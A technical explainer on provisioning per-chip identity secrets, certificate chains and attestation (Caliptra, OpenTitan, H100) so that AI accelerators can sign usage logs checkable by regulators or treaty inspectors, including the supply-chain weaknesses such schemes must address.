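# Device identity keys and DICE attestation for AI accelerators: provisioning, signing and checking usage logs

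## Setting out what a signed usage log has to prove

An AI accelerator, such as NVIDIA's H100, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Developers train their largest models on thousands of these chips at once, over weeks or months. A usage log records what one chip did, such as the hours it ran, the number of operations it performed, or the model in its memory. If the chip cryptographically signs each entry, an outsider can check where the record came from without having to trust the owner.

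Demand for usage records comes mostly from regulation and proposed treaties. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps on numbers with fractional parts). A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above a threshold, until another order revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 hardware mechanisms, reports that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own reports, and that none of them has set up an independent technical check on the figures.

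### Who proposes signed records, and for what

The idea of making the chip keep the record goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Shavit proposed it for governments overseeing companies on their territory and for states checking each other's compliance with an agreement, and assumed in both cases an opponent who would break the rule if it could still appear compliant. At random moments, the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) would freeze the chip, copy out the model weights in its memory and compute a short fingerprint of the copy. The chip would then either store the fingerprint in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it and send it to a server that the inspecting side trusts. If it sent the fingerprint, it could not resume work until the server acknowledged receipt. The owner would later have to produce the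 full copy and a training history that accounts for it.

A well-resourced owner has unlimited physical access to the chip and can eventually undermine its protections, so Shavit did not expect signatures to be enough. Inspectors would also examine a random sample of chips for signs of tampering. For an owner with 100,000 chips and a forbidden run of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, Shavit calculated that 771 chip inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a participating chip within 30 days.

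Later proposals mostly require a trustworthy count, which is simpler than weight snapshots. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a data centre that keeps a registry of its chips' activities and then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, propose on-chip meters that count clock cycles or operations, with each reading signed using a key specific to that chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds receipts that travel with intermediate results from one chip to the next, so that the operations behind a finished model can be summed without double counting.

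*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, treats the chip's own security features as one of six layers of verification. The other five are network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for the on-chip layer. A state that doubts the company behind the chip also has reason to doubt the log.

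### The cryptography in brief

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and nobody can in practice find a second file that gives the same string. An owner who has handed over the hash of a set of weights therefore cannot later pass off different weights as the originals.

A key pair consists of a private key, which its holder keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. A signature is a value computed from a message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

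A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. For example, the vendor signs a statement that a given key belongs to the chip with a given serial number. An inspector can then use the vendor's public key to check all the certificates, instead of collecting the keys of thousands of chips one by one.

A root of trust is a component that the checker has to assume behaves correctly, because no lower component produces evidence about it. On a chip, this is typically hardware or unchangeable start-up code. The checker also needs its own starting point, usually the vendor's top-level public key, which it obtains and stores in advance.

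An attestation is a device's signed statement about its own identity, firmware and configuration. The device describes its firmware by a measurement, which in this field means a hash of a piece of firmware or configuration. The checker compares the measurement with reference values, which are the measurements that the vendor declares good. A log entry records work the device did, which the attestation does not cover, and the entry is credible only if the device was in a good state when it wrote it.

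### The parties and their interests

The vendor designs and sells the accelerator and issues its identity certificates. It wants to sell in as many countries as it can, and signed logs might help. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that governments may feel less need to extend export controls if they are confident they can see how chips are used. The fab, which makes the silicon, and the test house, which checks the finished parts, both work for the vendor. Their job is to deliver working chips on time, and any secret put into a chip at this stage adds a production step and could leak.

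The owner buys and runs the accelerator. An honest owner wants uninterrupted work, confidentiality for its models and data, and protection against false accusations, while a dishonest one wants to break the rule and still have a log that shows no violation. The verifier checks the log, and may be a regulator, an inspector, a treaty partner, or a customer who rents the chip. It wants evidence it can trust even when the owner is a state with a good hardware laboratory.

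Ordinary attestation usually treats the device's owner as the party that might cheat. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues write in *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's description of how remote attestation fits together, that in many cases the owner must not be able to extract the device's keys or modify the part that signs. They describe the manufacturer as a party that the verifier typically trusts. It vouches for the chip and often supplies the reference values too. This arrangement is reasonable when a bank wants to check a server, but much harder to accept when the verifier is a foreign government. Shavit noted that the chipmaker and owner might collude on firmware with a hidden way to turn logging off.

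### One chip, one entry an hour

Suppose one accelerator in an owner's data centre signs a usage entry every hour for an outside inspector. Each entry contains the chip's serial number, the entry number, the total operations the chip has performed since it left the factory, the firmware measurement, and a signature over all of these. A year of uninterrupted running produces 8,760 entries.

At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the rate Shavit uses for an H100, an hour of full-speed work adds 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations to the running total. At that rate, one chip would need about 317 years to reach the EU threshold on its own. The inspector therefore has to add up logs from thousands of chips, and a small error in one log matters if an owner can repeat it on all of them. A fixed hourly schedule is tolerable because the running total covers the whole hour. Shavit's snapshots needed random timing because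 an owner could swap innocent weights into memory just before a scheduled one.

The inspector wants each entry to support four claims about its origin and place in the log, and a fifth about the number it records.

| Claim | What has to support it | Is a permanent identity key enough? |
|---|---|---|
| This chip made the entry | A signature under a key that only this chip holds, and the vendor's certificate for that key | Yes, while the key stays secret |
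| This firmware made it | A key or signed report that depends on the firmware | No |
| It is recent | A trustworthy clock, or a fresh value from outside | No |
| Nothing before it is missing | Entry numbers and a total that survive loss of power | No |
| The total is correct | A meter that the owner cannot reset or mislead | No |

A device identity key is the chip's permanent key pair, which the vendor certifies at manufacture. It identifies the chip only as long as no copy of the private key exists elsewhere. Anyone who extracts the private key can sign log entries on an ordinary computer, and checking the signatures will not reveal that the chip didn't produce them.

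The permanent key is also the same whichever firmware is running. On its own, its signature therefore doesn't show whether a log came from the approved firmware or from an altered program that halves every count. Shavit's remedy was to have chips accept only vendor-signed firmware, and to have the vendor sign only firmware that logs. But an owner could run an older version that doesn't log and install the approved one shortly before an inspection, so the inspector needs evidence about the firmware for every hour that the log covers. DICE addresses this by deriving keys from a chip's secret and the firmware the chip starts, so that different firmware has different keys.

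Proof of recency also has to come from outside the key. The usual method is a nonce, an unpredictable number that the inspector sends and the chip includes in what it signs. If the right nonce comes back, the chip signed after the inspector chose it. Birkholz and colleagues caution that the signed values may be much older than the signature. A reading taken on Monday and signed on Friday with Friday's nonce would pass the check. The firmware can prevent this by reading the meter at the time of signing.

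Numbering entries consecutively exposes a deletion from the middle of the log, provided that the owner cannot roll back the chip's counter. O'Gara and colleagues propose monotonic counters, which can only rise and which keep their value when the power is off. Permanent memory is slow to write and wears out with frequent use, so saving a fast-growing total at every change is impractical. They propose instead to save the total at intervals, perhaps once an hour, and to add a capacitor with enough charge to save it once more when the power fails. Without the capacitor, an owner could cut the power just before each hourly save and keep nearly an hour of work out of the total every time.

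Even a perfect signed log from one chip cannot show whether the owner has other chips that the inspector doesn't know about. O'Gara and colleagues warn of selective reporting, in which an owner declares some of the devices in a training run and conceals the rest. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate goal, and Shavit relied on tracking chips through the supply chain.

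### A valid signature on a wrong number

Present hardware looks weakest at ensuring that the total is correct. O'Gara and colleagues point out that when a secure module holds keys and signs data, its output cannot be trusted if the input has been corrupted, however correctly the module processed it. Accelerators already have performance counters for operations and memory traffic, but engineers built them for debugging, and users can reset them. If the owner resets such a counter halfway through an hour, the chip will sign a false total at the end of it, and the signature will still be valid, made with the right key by the approved firmware.

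A better meter has to be somewhere the owner cannot access. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the trustworthiness of a reading depends on whether the hardware takes it inside a secure enclosure, and on how far it relies on parts that are easy to attack or hard to audit. Nobody has yet shown such a meter working on an AI accelerator at the standard a treaty would need. Ansari lists on-chip metering among the mechanisms that still require research and development, meaning that they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari also judges reusing existing counters to be the weakest design against an adversary.

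Ansari rates remote attestation as near-term where it builds on commercial trusted execution environments, the isolated areas that some processors, including the H100, already provide for confidential work. A version that could withstand a state with physical possession of the chip still requires research and development. Ansari based these ratings on published work, not tests of chips, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, so the ratings may understate what vendors have built in private. They still suggest that the signing part of the scheme is closer to ready than the counting part.

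### Hiding use and inventing use

A fraudulent log can understate or overstate how much work a chip did. An owner might understate it to stay under a threshold or conceal a forbidden run. The owner can do this without the private key by resetting the meter, running other firmware, withholding entries or moving the work to an undeclared chip. The inspector can guard against this by expecting an entry for every hour and requiring the owner to explain any gap.

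Inventing use means producing entries for work that never took place. A government might want such entries to accuse a foreign company of breaking an agreement, and an owner who bills customers by the operation might want them to inflate the bills. An owner hiding forbidden work may also need them, because under the accounting that Baker and colleagues describe, declared uses must add up to the data centre's expected total. An owner who used 1,000 chip-hours on a forbidden run must therefore declare 1,000 chip-hours of permitted work that never happened. Each invented entry needs a valid signature, which requires a copied key, control of the firmware or the meter, or a vendor willing to certify a key that was never in a chip.

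A log that resists only one of these frauds is less useful than it seems. If anyone besides the chip can produce valid entries, an owner can claim that a genuine record of a forbidden run was forged, and the inspector cannot disprove the claim from the log alone.

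## Putting a unique secret into each chip

In the factory, each chip gets a random device secret, called the Unique Device Secret (UDS) in specifications. The chip calculates its private identity keys from this secret by a fixed method, so anyone with a copy of the secret can calculate the same keys.

Most designs keep the secret in fuses, which are one-time programmable memory cells on the chip. A programming pulse changes a cell permanently, and the cell keeps its value without power. Firmware updates can't replace a secret stored in fuses, which helps against tampering but also means an update can't replace a leaked secret. Chips also use fuses to record which stage of production they have reached.

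Each chip's secret must be unpredictable and unique, and nobody may keep a copy. An outsider can partly test whether the secrets are random and unique by collecting the public keys of many chips. No measurement on a finished chip can reveal whether somebody copied its secret before it left the factory, so evidence about copying has to come from the chip's design and the way the factory works.

### Where the secret comes from

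The chip can generate the secret itself with a true random number generator, a circuit that turns electrical noise into bits. It can then write those bits straight into its own fuses, so no outside machine handles them. Richardson (2025) points out in the Internet-Draft *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* that the device may lack a verifiable random number generator. Production managers also complain that, when keys are generated on the device, the line may have to wait for the vendor's certificate authority to reply about each device's key.

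Chips test their own random-number generators. CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project, maintains Caliptra, an open-source security block that designers can build into data-centre chips. Under the default settings in the *Caliptra* specification for the start-up code, a test fails if a noise source gives the same bit 41 times in a row, which a fair source would do about once in a trillion attempts. Such tests catch a broken generator, but not one that its designer has rigged to give a predictable sequence that looks random. The rest of the chip also supplies the test limits and can make the generator skip its conditioning step, which evens out the raw noise. An inspector would therefore want to know which settings were in force when the chip generated its secret.

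Alternatively, a hardware security module (HSM), a hardened device that holds keys and uses them without releasing them, can generate the secret outside the chip and inject it. The vendor can test one HSM's randomness far more thoroughly than that of every chip, and can prepare secrets in advance so the production line doesn't wait. However, a copy of the secret then exists outside the chip, at least briefly, and Richardson warns that people in the factory or compromised equipment could take it. A factory that generates each secret on the spot and never stores it gives a thief much less time, but loses most of the convenience.

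Encryption can hide an injected secret from the test machine that passes it on. OpenTitan is an open-source security chip design. In its *Device Provisioning*, the chip first makes a temporary key pair and sends out the public key with a code that proves the message came from a genuine chip. The hardware security module (HSM) checks the code, generates the secrets and encrypts them so only this chip can read them. The chip then decrypts them and writes them to its permanent memory. Outside the chip, the secrets are readable only in the HSM.

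Richardson describes another variant of injection, in which the silicon supplier puts a secret into each chip and sends a copy to the company building the finished device. The copies usually travel in batches, often by courier. The device maker calculates each chip's key pair in its own offices, perhaps in another country, certifies the public half and is supposed to destroy the private half. This keeps the private keys out of a busy assembly plant. But the method is a poor choice for signing usage logs, because the inspector has to trust both companies and any courier.

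A vendor can also have the chip combine bits from its own generator with a value that the factory supplies. If the chip uses a sound hash function, nobody can predict the result without knowing both inputs, so a weak generator or a leaky HSM alone doesn't expose the secret. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* describes a chip that, at every start, combines a root key in fuses, a second key in flash memory and a third secret built into its logic gates. A thief who reads only the fuses can't calculate the identity key, but a vendor that injected the two stored keys and designed the gates could know all three secrets.

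Finally, the chip can read a secret from physical variation in its own silicon, using a physically unclonable function. One common design uses memory cells that settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Tiny manufacturing differences determine which value each cell takes, and most cells take the same value every time. Some don't, so the factory enrols the chip by taking a first reading and storing correction data, which the chip later uses to rebuild exactly the same secret. An attacker who images the memory of an unpowered chip finds only the correction data. But using such a function doesn't prove that no copy of the secret exists. Richardson mentions these functions as one possible basis for the secrets that a supplier shares with a device maker.

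| Method | Who could have seen the secret | Evidence that nobody kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip generates it | Nobody, unless the designer rigged the generator or left a way to read the value | Published circuit design and start-up code, and a check that the silicon matches |
| HSM injects it | Whoever controls the HSM, and the test machine's operator if the secret travels unencrypted | The HSM's software, settings and audit log, with independent witnesses |
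| Supplier shares it with the device maker | Staff at both companies and whoever carries the file | Records of destruction, which cannot rule out an earlier copy |
| Mixture | Anyone who has every ingredient | Good evidence for one ingredient, and for mixing inside the chip |
| Physical variation | Nobody, unless the chip gave out the value at enrolment | Published enrolment code, and a check that the silicon matches |

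On-chip generation looks like the best basis for a treaty or regulation because the evidence for it is mostly technical, while evidence about an HSM depends much more on trusting the people who ran it. With Caliptra, anyone can read the published code and confirm that it creates the secret inside the chip. To rely on this for a particular accelerator, an inspector also has to know that the vendor used the code unchanged and that the fab built the published circuit.

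### Which firm has the chip at each stage

Several parties handle a chip before the vendor sells it. The fab makes a wafer, a disc of silicon carrying many copies of the chip, each called a die. At wafer test, a machine touches each die with fine needles to check that it works. During packaging, a factory cuts up the wafer and mounts each good die in a housing with electrical contacts. In an H100, the package also contains the 80 gigabytes of memory next to the processor. At final test, a machine checks the packaged chip.

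The fab or a separate test house may run wafer test. An outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) contractor often does the packaging and final test. OpenTitan's published flow shows one way to divide the work between them.

| Stage | Who usually handles the chip | What happens in OpenTitan's flow |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer manufacture | Fab | Any secret built into the logic gates becomes part of the silicon |
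| Wafer test | Fab or test house | The tester unlocks the die, tests it, writes a non-secret identifier and can lock it for transport |
| Packaging | Test house | The die stays locked |
| Final test | Test house, with the vendor's HSM on site | The tester unlocks and retests the chip, which then receives or generates its secrets |

If the secrets are added at final test, the fab never handles them. OpenTitan assumes that neither the fab nor the test house can keep a secret, and trusts only the chip and a server with an HSM on the factory floor. It also assumes that the two firms don't collude to defeat the code a chip uses to show the HSM that it is genuine. The risk seems to be that the fab can learn what is in the circuit and the test house controls the connection to the HSM, so together they might get the HSM to treat an ordinary computer as a new chip. A government with influence over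 both firms would break the assumption that they don't collude, and for many accelerators both firms are in the same country.

Caliptra gives less assurance about the factory. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* main specification describes operational security during manufacturing as critical but out of scope. Its *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* recommends a sequence, but nothing in the guide is a condition for using the Caliptra trademark. A chip with the Caliptra name may therefore have received its secret by another route, so an inspector should ask for the actual procedure.

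### Caliptra's sequence from raw chip to locked secret

The H100 uses NVIDIA's own closed design instead of Caliptra, but Caliptra is the more useful example because its steps are public in enough detail to check.

Each Caliptra chip has a lifecycle controller, a small circuit that tracks the chip's production stage and opens or closes its debug connections accordingly. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, a slide deck by Trippel, Munjal and other engineers at Google and Microsoft, explains that the controller stores the stage in fuses as a counter that can only rise. Restarting the chip therefore doesn't return it to an earlier stage.

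Moving a chip to its next stage often requires a token, a 16-byte value that works like a password. The tester burns these tokens into the fuses early in production, except for the one that opens a raw chip for testing. That token is needed before any have been burned, so the designers build it into the circuit, and it is presumably the same in every chip of that design.

Debug ports and test scan both affect how safe a chip's secret is. A debug port, usually one that follows the JTAG standard, lets an engineer control a processor and inspect its memory. Test scan gives deeper access, and can read the state of the circuit's internal storage cells to find manufacturing defects. Leaving scan open would put the secret at serious risk.

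| Lifecycle state | Open access | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Lifecycle controller only | Supplies the built-in token |
| Test-unlocked | Debug ports and full test scan | Tests the chip and burns the tokens for later steps |
| Test-locked | Lifecycle controller only | Moves or stores the chip safely |
| Manufacturing | Lifecycle controller, and a chip-wide port if the designer allows it | Has the chip burn its secret, and burns most other fuses |
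| Production | Lifecycle controller only | Ships the chip |

A chip starts out raw, with every fuse at zero and nearly all functions disabled. The tester sends the built-in token to move it into a test-unlocked state. There are eight test-unlocked states and matching locked states, so the tester can lock the chip for transport and unlock it again several times. When testing is complete, another token moves the chip into the manufacturing state, and scan access is disabled. The chip creates its secret only after this step.

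Caliptra calls the value in the fuses a seed, because the hardware processes it once more before use. The start-up code sits in read-only memory that nobody can change after manufacture, and it creates the seed as follows:

1. The tester sets a request bit and restarts the chip.
2. The start-up code sees the request and confirms that the chip is in the manufacturing state.
3. It reads 512 bits from the chip's own random number generator.
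4. It passes them to the fuse controller in pieces of 32 or 64 bits, which takes 16 or 8 writes.
5. It tells the fuse controller to calculate a digest, a checksum over that group of fuses, and to burn that too. The digest locks the group against any further writing.
6. It reports success or failure, and the tester reads the result.

The tester requests a seed but neither supplies nor receives it. After the lock, nobody can replace the seed with one they chose, though the chip can still erase it at the end of the chip's life. Once the seed is in place, the chip calculates its identity key and produces a certificate request. Another token then moves the chip into production.

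CHIPS Alliance also allows a factory to inject the seed from an HSM, or to mix the two sources. The main specification, revision 2.1, gives the seed as 384 bits in that passage, but the step-by-step instructions directly below have the chip read 512 bits. The current figure is 512 bits. The start-up code specification for version 2.1 gives a 512-bit fuse register, and the fuse map for version 2.1.1 reserves 64 bytes (512 bits). The 384 figure is probably left over from an earlier version, and a designer who relied on it would reserve 16 bytes too few.

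A second inconsistency matters more for security. CHIPS Alliance writes in the provisioning guide that debug access opens again in the manufacturing state, but its access table for that state has the processors' debug ports closed and scan off. The table is more likely to be right, because Trippel and colleagues give the same one and the start-up code has a separate procedure for opening the ports. In that procedure, the tester sends a 256-bit value, and the chip hashes it and opens debugging if the result matches a hash in its fuses. The value the tester sends therefore deserves nearly as much protection as the secret, at least until the chip moves into production.

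The tokens are a weak point too. The tester burns them while the chip's debug and test access is open, and in OpenTitan's flow they reach each die unencrypted, so the test house may well know them. One of Caliptra's tokens lets the vendor examine a faulty chip returned by a customer. It opens the debug ports and full test scan, as in the test-unlocked state. CHIPS Alliance provides for erasing the secret fuses when a chip enters its final scrap state, but the guide doesn't mention erasing them on returned chips. A vendor whose chips sign usage logs would be safer if it kept a different return token for each chip, withheld the list from the test house, and erased the seed before opening a returned chip.

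A chip can enter the scrap state from any other state without a token. An owner who can reach the right pins might use this to destroy a chip's identity before an inspection. That would end the log, but existing signatures could still be verified.

Before a chip in production allows debugging, it sends out its identifier and a 48-byte random number. It unlocks only if the response has a valid signature from an authorised key. Up to eight keys can be authorised, each with its own level of access. Whoever holds them can unlock chips already in an owner's data centre, so an inspector also has to ask about the keys.

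Who carries out these steps also matters, and Trippel and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. A vendor selling on the open market provisions the secret and certifies the key itself. A vendor building for one large customer provisions the secret, but the customer certifies the key when the chips arrive. A company that designs chips for its own use handles every step, as Google could with the TPUs in its own data centres. The third arrangement raises a concern for usage logs, because the party under inspection also decides how each chip gets its secret. An inspector would need evidence from the factory even if no outside vendor were involved.

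### What the obfuscation key protects

Each time the chip starts from power-off, a hardware circuit in Caliptra produces the device secret by decrypting the seed in the fuses with an obfuscation key. The hardware uses the secret to derive the chip's identity and then clears it. When the chip generates its own seed, the factory doesn't have to encrypt it, because the circuit treats the random bits in the fuses as encrypted data. The start-up code that wrote the seed can never read the device secret.

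CHIPS Alliance calls this a class RTL key. RTL, or register-transfer level, is the form in which engineers write a circuit's design, and a class is a family of identical chips, which all share the key. Without the design, an attacker who reads the fuses under a microscope, or a factory worker who supplied the seeds, still can't calculate the identity keys.

Obfuscating the seeds does not protect them from anyone who has the obfuscation key. If the key is a constant in the design, the vendor's designers can look it up, and the fab could recover it from the layout it receives. A thief who gets a file of 10,000 obfuscated seeds needs only that one key to recover them all, and taking apart a single chip might be enough to get it.

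The key doesn't prevent duplicates either. CHIPS Alliance advises vendors to ask whether the equipment that injects seeds could put the same seed into several devices. Two chips of one class with the same seed would have the same device secret and identity key, so a signature from one would pass as the other's. An owner could then let the declared chip sit idle and sign its log entries while an undeclared duplicate did the forbidden work. An inspector can look for duplicates by comparing the public keys of all declared chips, but this wouldn't reveal an undeclared one.

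The Caliptra specification excludes attacks that open the package or strip layers from the silicon, although it recommends shielding the fuses. A state that owns the chips and has a good laboratory can attempt such attacks. Shavit's proposal to inspect a sample of chips for physical tampering would detect some of them, if the attack leaves marks and the owner has to keep the chip in service.

### What vendors disclose about their own chips

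NVIDIA says it burns a different private identity key into the fuses of every H100 and retains the public key so that it can issue a certificate. It doesn't say where the key is generated. If the chip generates it, the private key may never have existed anywhere else. If an HSM generates it, assurance that the key is secret depends on what NVIDIA and its contractors did with it. Retaining the public key is harmless, but an inspector can't learn anything about the private key from it.

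*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 study by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, examines the security of the H100, the leading AI accelerator. It reports that only one processor on the chip, called SEC2, can access the identity key. Because the firmware is closed and NVIDIA publishes few technical details, the researchers relied on NVIDIA's patents and public papers and on watching the traffic between the driver and the chip. Their findings cover access to the key after manufacture, but people outside NVIDIA and its suppliers still don't know who saw it during manufacture.

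Intel has been more explicit about processors with SGX, its trusted execution environment. According to a 2016 Intel paper, each processor has two root secrets in its fuses. Intel generates the first, the root provisioning key, in an HSM at a dedicated facility and keeps a copy, because the processor later uses this key to prove to Intel that it is genuine. The processor uses the second, the root seal key, to encrypt data for later use, and Intel says it tries to leave no trace of that key in the factory. Usage logs depend on the processor's identity, so Intel's copy of the provisioning key is a greater risk to them than a copy of the seal key would be.

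AMD's server processors sign attestations with a versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK). The chip derives the VCEK from secrets unique to it and from the version numbers of its security firmware, so a firmware update produces a new key. AMD runs a public service that supplies the matching certificate for a given chip and version, so nobody has to bring the chip back after an update. To certify keys for firmware that did not exist when the chip was made, AMD presumably keeps a copy of the chip's secrets, or of values derived from them, outside the chip, unless it calculated a very large number of public keys in advance.

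Apple describes nearly the opposite approach in its platform security guide. During manufacture, a security processor inside each recent iPhone or Mac chip generates a unique identifier with its own random number generator and writes it to the fuses. According to Apple, the value is never visible outside the device, and neither Apple nor its suppliers can store it. Apple uses the identifier mainly to protect data on the device, which doesn't require Apple to have a copy. This is Apple's own account, but it shows that a company can generate secrets on the chip for hundreds of millions of devices. Vendors seem able to tolerate the delay this adds on the production line.

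### Stolen SIM keys and weak smart-card keys

The best-known case of secrets reportedly leaking from a supplier involves Gemalto, then the largest maker of SIM cards. Each SIM contains a secret key, and the phone company needs a copy to recognise the card and encrypt calls. Gemalto therefore generated the keys, put them into cards and sent lists of keys to its customers. In February 2015, *The Intercept* reported that the British and American signals intelligence agencies, GCHQ and the NSA, had broken into Gemalto's network and collected large numbers of keys, many of them while they were being sent to phone companies. The report relied on a 2010 GCHQ document that Edward Snowden had leaked.

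Gemalto investigated and replied within a week that it had reasonable grounds to believe the agencies had attacked it in 2010 and 2011. It said the intruders had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale, partly because it had by then introduced a secure way of sending keys to most customers. Outsiders have never been able to establish how many keys the agencies obtained. Gemalto did not detect the theft, which stayed hidden for about five years until a leak from the agency exposed it. When the thief may be an intelligence service, a vendor's honest statement that it knows of no stolen secrets is weak evidence that none were stolen.

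An accelerator maker can avoid Gemalto's arrangement by having each chip generate its own secret, so that there is no list of secrets to steal. A verifier needs only the chip's public key, whereas a phone company has to hold each SIM's secret because both sides use the same key.

Generation on the chip has failed as well, without any theft. Infineon, a German chipmaker, supplied security chips for identity cards, laptops and authentication devices. Its software generated keys for RSA, a signature method that depends on two large secret prime numbers, whose product forms part of the public key. Good software picks the primes almost at random. To save time, Infineon's picked only primes *p* of the form

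*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

where *M* is a fixed product of many small primes, and *k* and *a* are the only random parts. They leave far fewer possibilities than a free choice of prime would, few enough for an attacker to work out the private key from the public one.

A team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic discovered the flaw, now called ROCA. They had been collecting public keys from many cards and programs to see whether they could tell which software had generated a key, and Infineon's keys stood out. They told the company in February 2017 and published in October. They estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key, a common size, would take one processor core at most about 140 years, but an attacker could split the work among thousands of rented cores. Estonia had to replace the certificates on roughly 750,000 identity cards. The flawed software had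 been in use since at least 2012, and the chips had passed formal security certification.

The private keys in the Infineon case had never left the chips, so an audit of the factory for stolen copies would have found nothing wrong. The researchers could spot the flaw because an RSA public key preserves a trace of how the software chose the primes. Accelerators such as the H100 use elliptic-curve keys, which don't require choosing primes. This shortcut therefore can't arise, but the public keys look random even when the secret behind them is weak. An inspector with a list of these public keys can find two chips that share a key. To find a biased random number generator, the inspector would generally need its design and samples of its raw output, both of which the vendor would have to provide.

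## Certifying the key: the chain from the chip to the vendor's root

A new chip can calculate its own identity key, but an outsider who sees the public key has no reason to believe it came from a chip. The vendor therefore certifies the key through its provisioning CA, a certificate authority that it runs on or near the production line, with the CA's private key held in a hardware security module (HSM). Trust in every log entry the chip signs depends on this certificate, so an inspector needs to know how the chip's public key got to the HSM and who could have swapped it on the way.

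### From the chip to the HSM and back

The chip applies for its certificate with a signing request. This is a short file containing the public key and some details for the certificate, such as the chip's identifier, and the chip signs it with the matching private key. Caliptra chips produce the request in the manufacturing state, after they have burned their seed. CHIPS Alliance sets out the chip's part in the start-up code specification, and CHIPS Alliance covers the tester and the HSM in the provisioning guide. Together they give this sequence:

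1. The tester sets a request bit and lets the chip start.
2. The start-up code calculates an intermediate value from the device secret, clears the secret, and derives the identity key pair from the intermediate value.
3. It writes the public key into a request, signs the request with the private key, and checks its own signature.
4. It prepares another request in the same way for a second key pair.
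5. It adds an authentication code and leaves everything in a memory area that the tester can read.
6. The tester copies the file out and forwards it to the HSM.
7. The HSM checks the authentication code and signs the certificate.

The chip has two key pairs because it supports two signature methods, ECDSA and ML-DSA-87. ECDSA is the elliptic-curve method in common use today, but a quantum computer could in principle work out its private key from the public one. ML-DSA-87 is newer and should withstand such an attack. An inspector who expects to rely on the same chips for many years has some reason to want both.

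Caliptra never reads the finished certificate, but the larger chip around it has to provide the certificate when a verifier asks. To save storage, CHIPS Alliance recommends burning only the HSM's signature into fuses and rebuilding the rest from a template in the firmware. That is practical for ECDSA, whose signatures take 96 bytes. According to Trippel and colleagues, an ML-DSA-87 signature takes 4,627 bytes, which would need about 37,000 fuse bits, so vendors will probably store it elsewhere. Where it is stored makes little difference to security, because if an owner alters the certificate, the signature check fails and the chip cannot prove its identity.

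### Why the request needs protection

The signature on the request proves only that whoever wrote the request holds the private key, not where that key is stored. An employee at the test house could generate a key pair on a laptop, fill in a request with a plausible chip identifier, sign it and send it to the HSM. If the HSM checks only the signature, it will return a valid certificate, and the laptop can then sign usage logs as if it were an accelerator.

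CHIPS Alliance's commentary on the identity key describes an attack in which someone in the supply chain gets between the chip and the provisioning CA and submits their own signing request. The Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes open designs for data-centre hardware, identifies the same weakness in the standard command for fetching a signing request from a finished device. The request is signed only with the new key, so the recipient can't tell which device sent it.

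CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that Caliptra 1.0 alone does not fully protect the identity key's certification, and advises vendors to analyse the threats to their own production process. A vendor using version 1.0 may have protected its certificate requests well, perhaps by putting the tester and HSM in a guarded room, but an inspector would have to ask the vendor what protections it used.

CHIPS Alliance notes that vendors have their own incentive to deal with the problem, because they use the same identity chain when customers return faulty chips and when customers run confidential work. This gives a vendor strong reason to stop strangers from passing off laptops as its products, but less commercial reason to guard against a large customer that quietly obtains a few extra certificates.

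Caliptra 2.x adds a message authentication code, a short value that only someone with the right secret can calculate from a message. The start-up code calculates it from the request and a secret that the vendor has placed in the chip. The HSM has the same secret, repeats the calculation, and refuses to sign if the results differ. The employee's laptop doesn't have the secret, so the HSM rejects its request. Replaying a genuine request doesn't help either, because the key the HSM certifies is still inside a genuine chip.

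The start-up code specification is ambiguous here. Its instructions calculate a separate code for each of the two requests, but its file layout has room for only a single 64-byte code that covers the whole file. Anyone writing the HSM's software would have to settle the question from the published source code.

A secret shared by every chip of a design has the same weakness as the obfuscation key, because the fab may know it and an attacker may get it from a single chip. Either could then authenticate requests from any computer, so an inspector should ask who has had access to the secret. The HSM can limit misuse by refusing to certify two different keys for one chip identifier. An attacker would then have to use an identifier that belongs to no real chip, which an inspector could notice by comparing the certificates with production records.

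The Open Compute Project's unfinished draft avoids shared secrets. The device puts the request inside an outer message and signs that message with a key that already has a certificate. The message includes a random number newly chosen by the requester, so an old request will be rejected. Because the device must already have a certificate, the method suits an owner who wants to issue its own certificate for a chip it has bought, but the vendor can't use it to issue the first one.

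### Reading a device certificate

CHIPS Alliance specifies field by field what the vendor's certificate for a Caliptra chip must contain. The certificate uses X.509, the same format as website certificates.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Serial number | 20 bytes from a hash of the public key, with two bits fixed |
| Subject name | "Caliptra 1.0 IDevID" and the full hash of the public key |
| Device identifier | A value the factory burned into the chip's fuses |
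| Expiry date | One second before midnight on 31 December 9999 |
| Permitted use | Signing certificates |
| Authority status | The chip is a certificate authority, with up to five intermediate certificates below it |
| Address of a revocation service | Recommended, not required |

The certificate's serial number is unrelated to the number printed on the product. It is derived from a hash of the public key, so an inspector can recalculate it to check whether the vendor followed the specification. Serial numbers derived this way have no order, so an inspector can't detect a missing certificate by looking for a gap. If the vendor numbered its certificates sequentially, an inspector who had seen 500 and 502 could ask what happened to 501.

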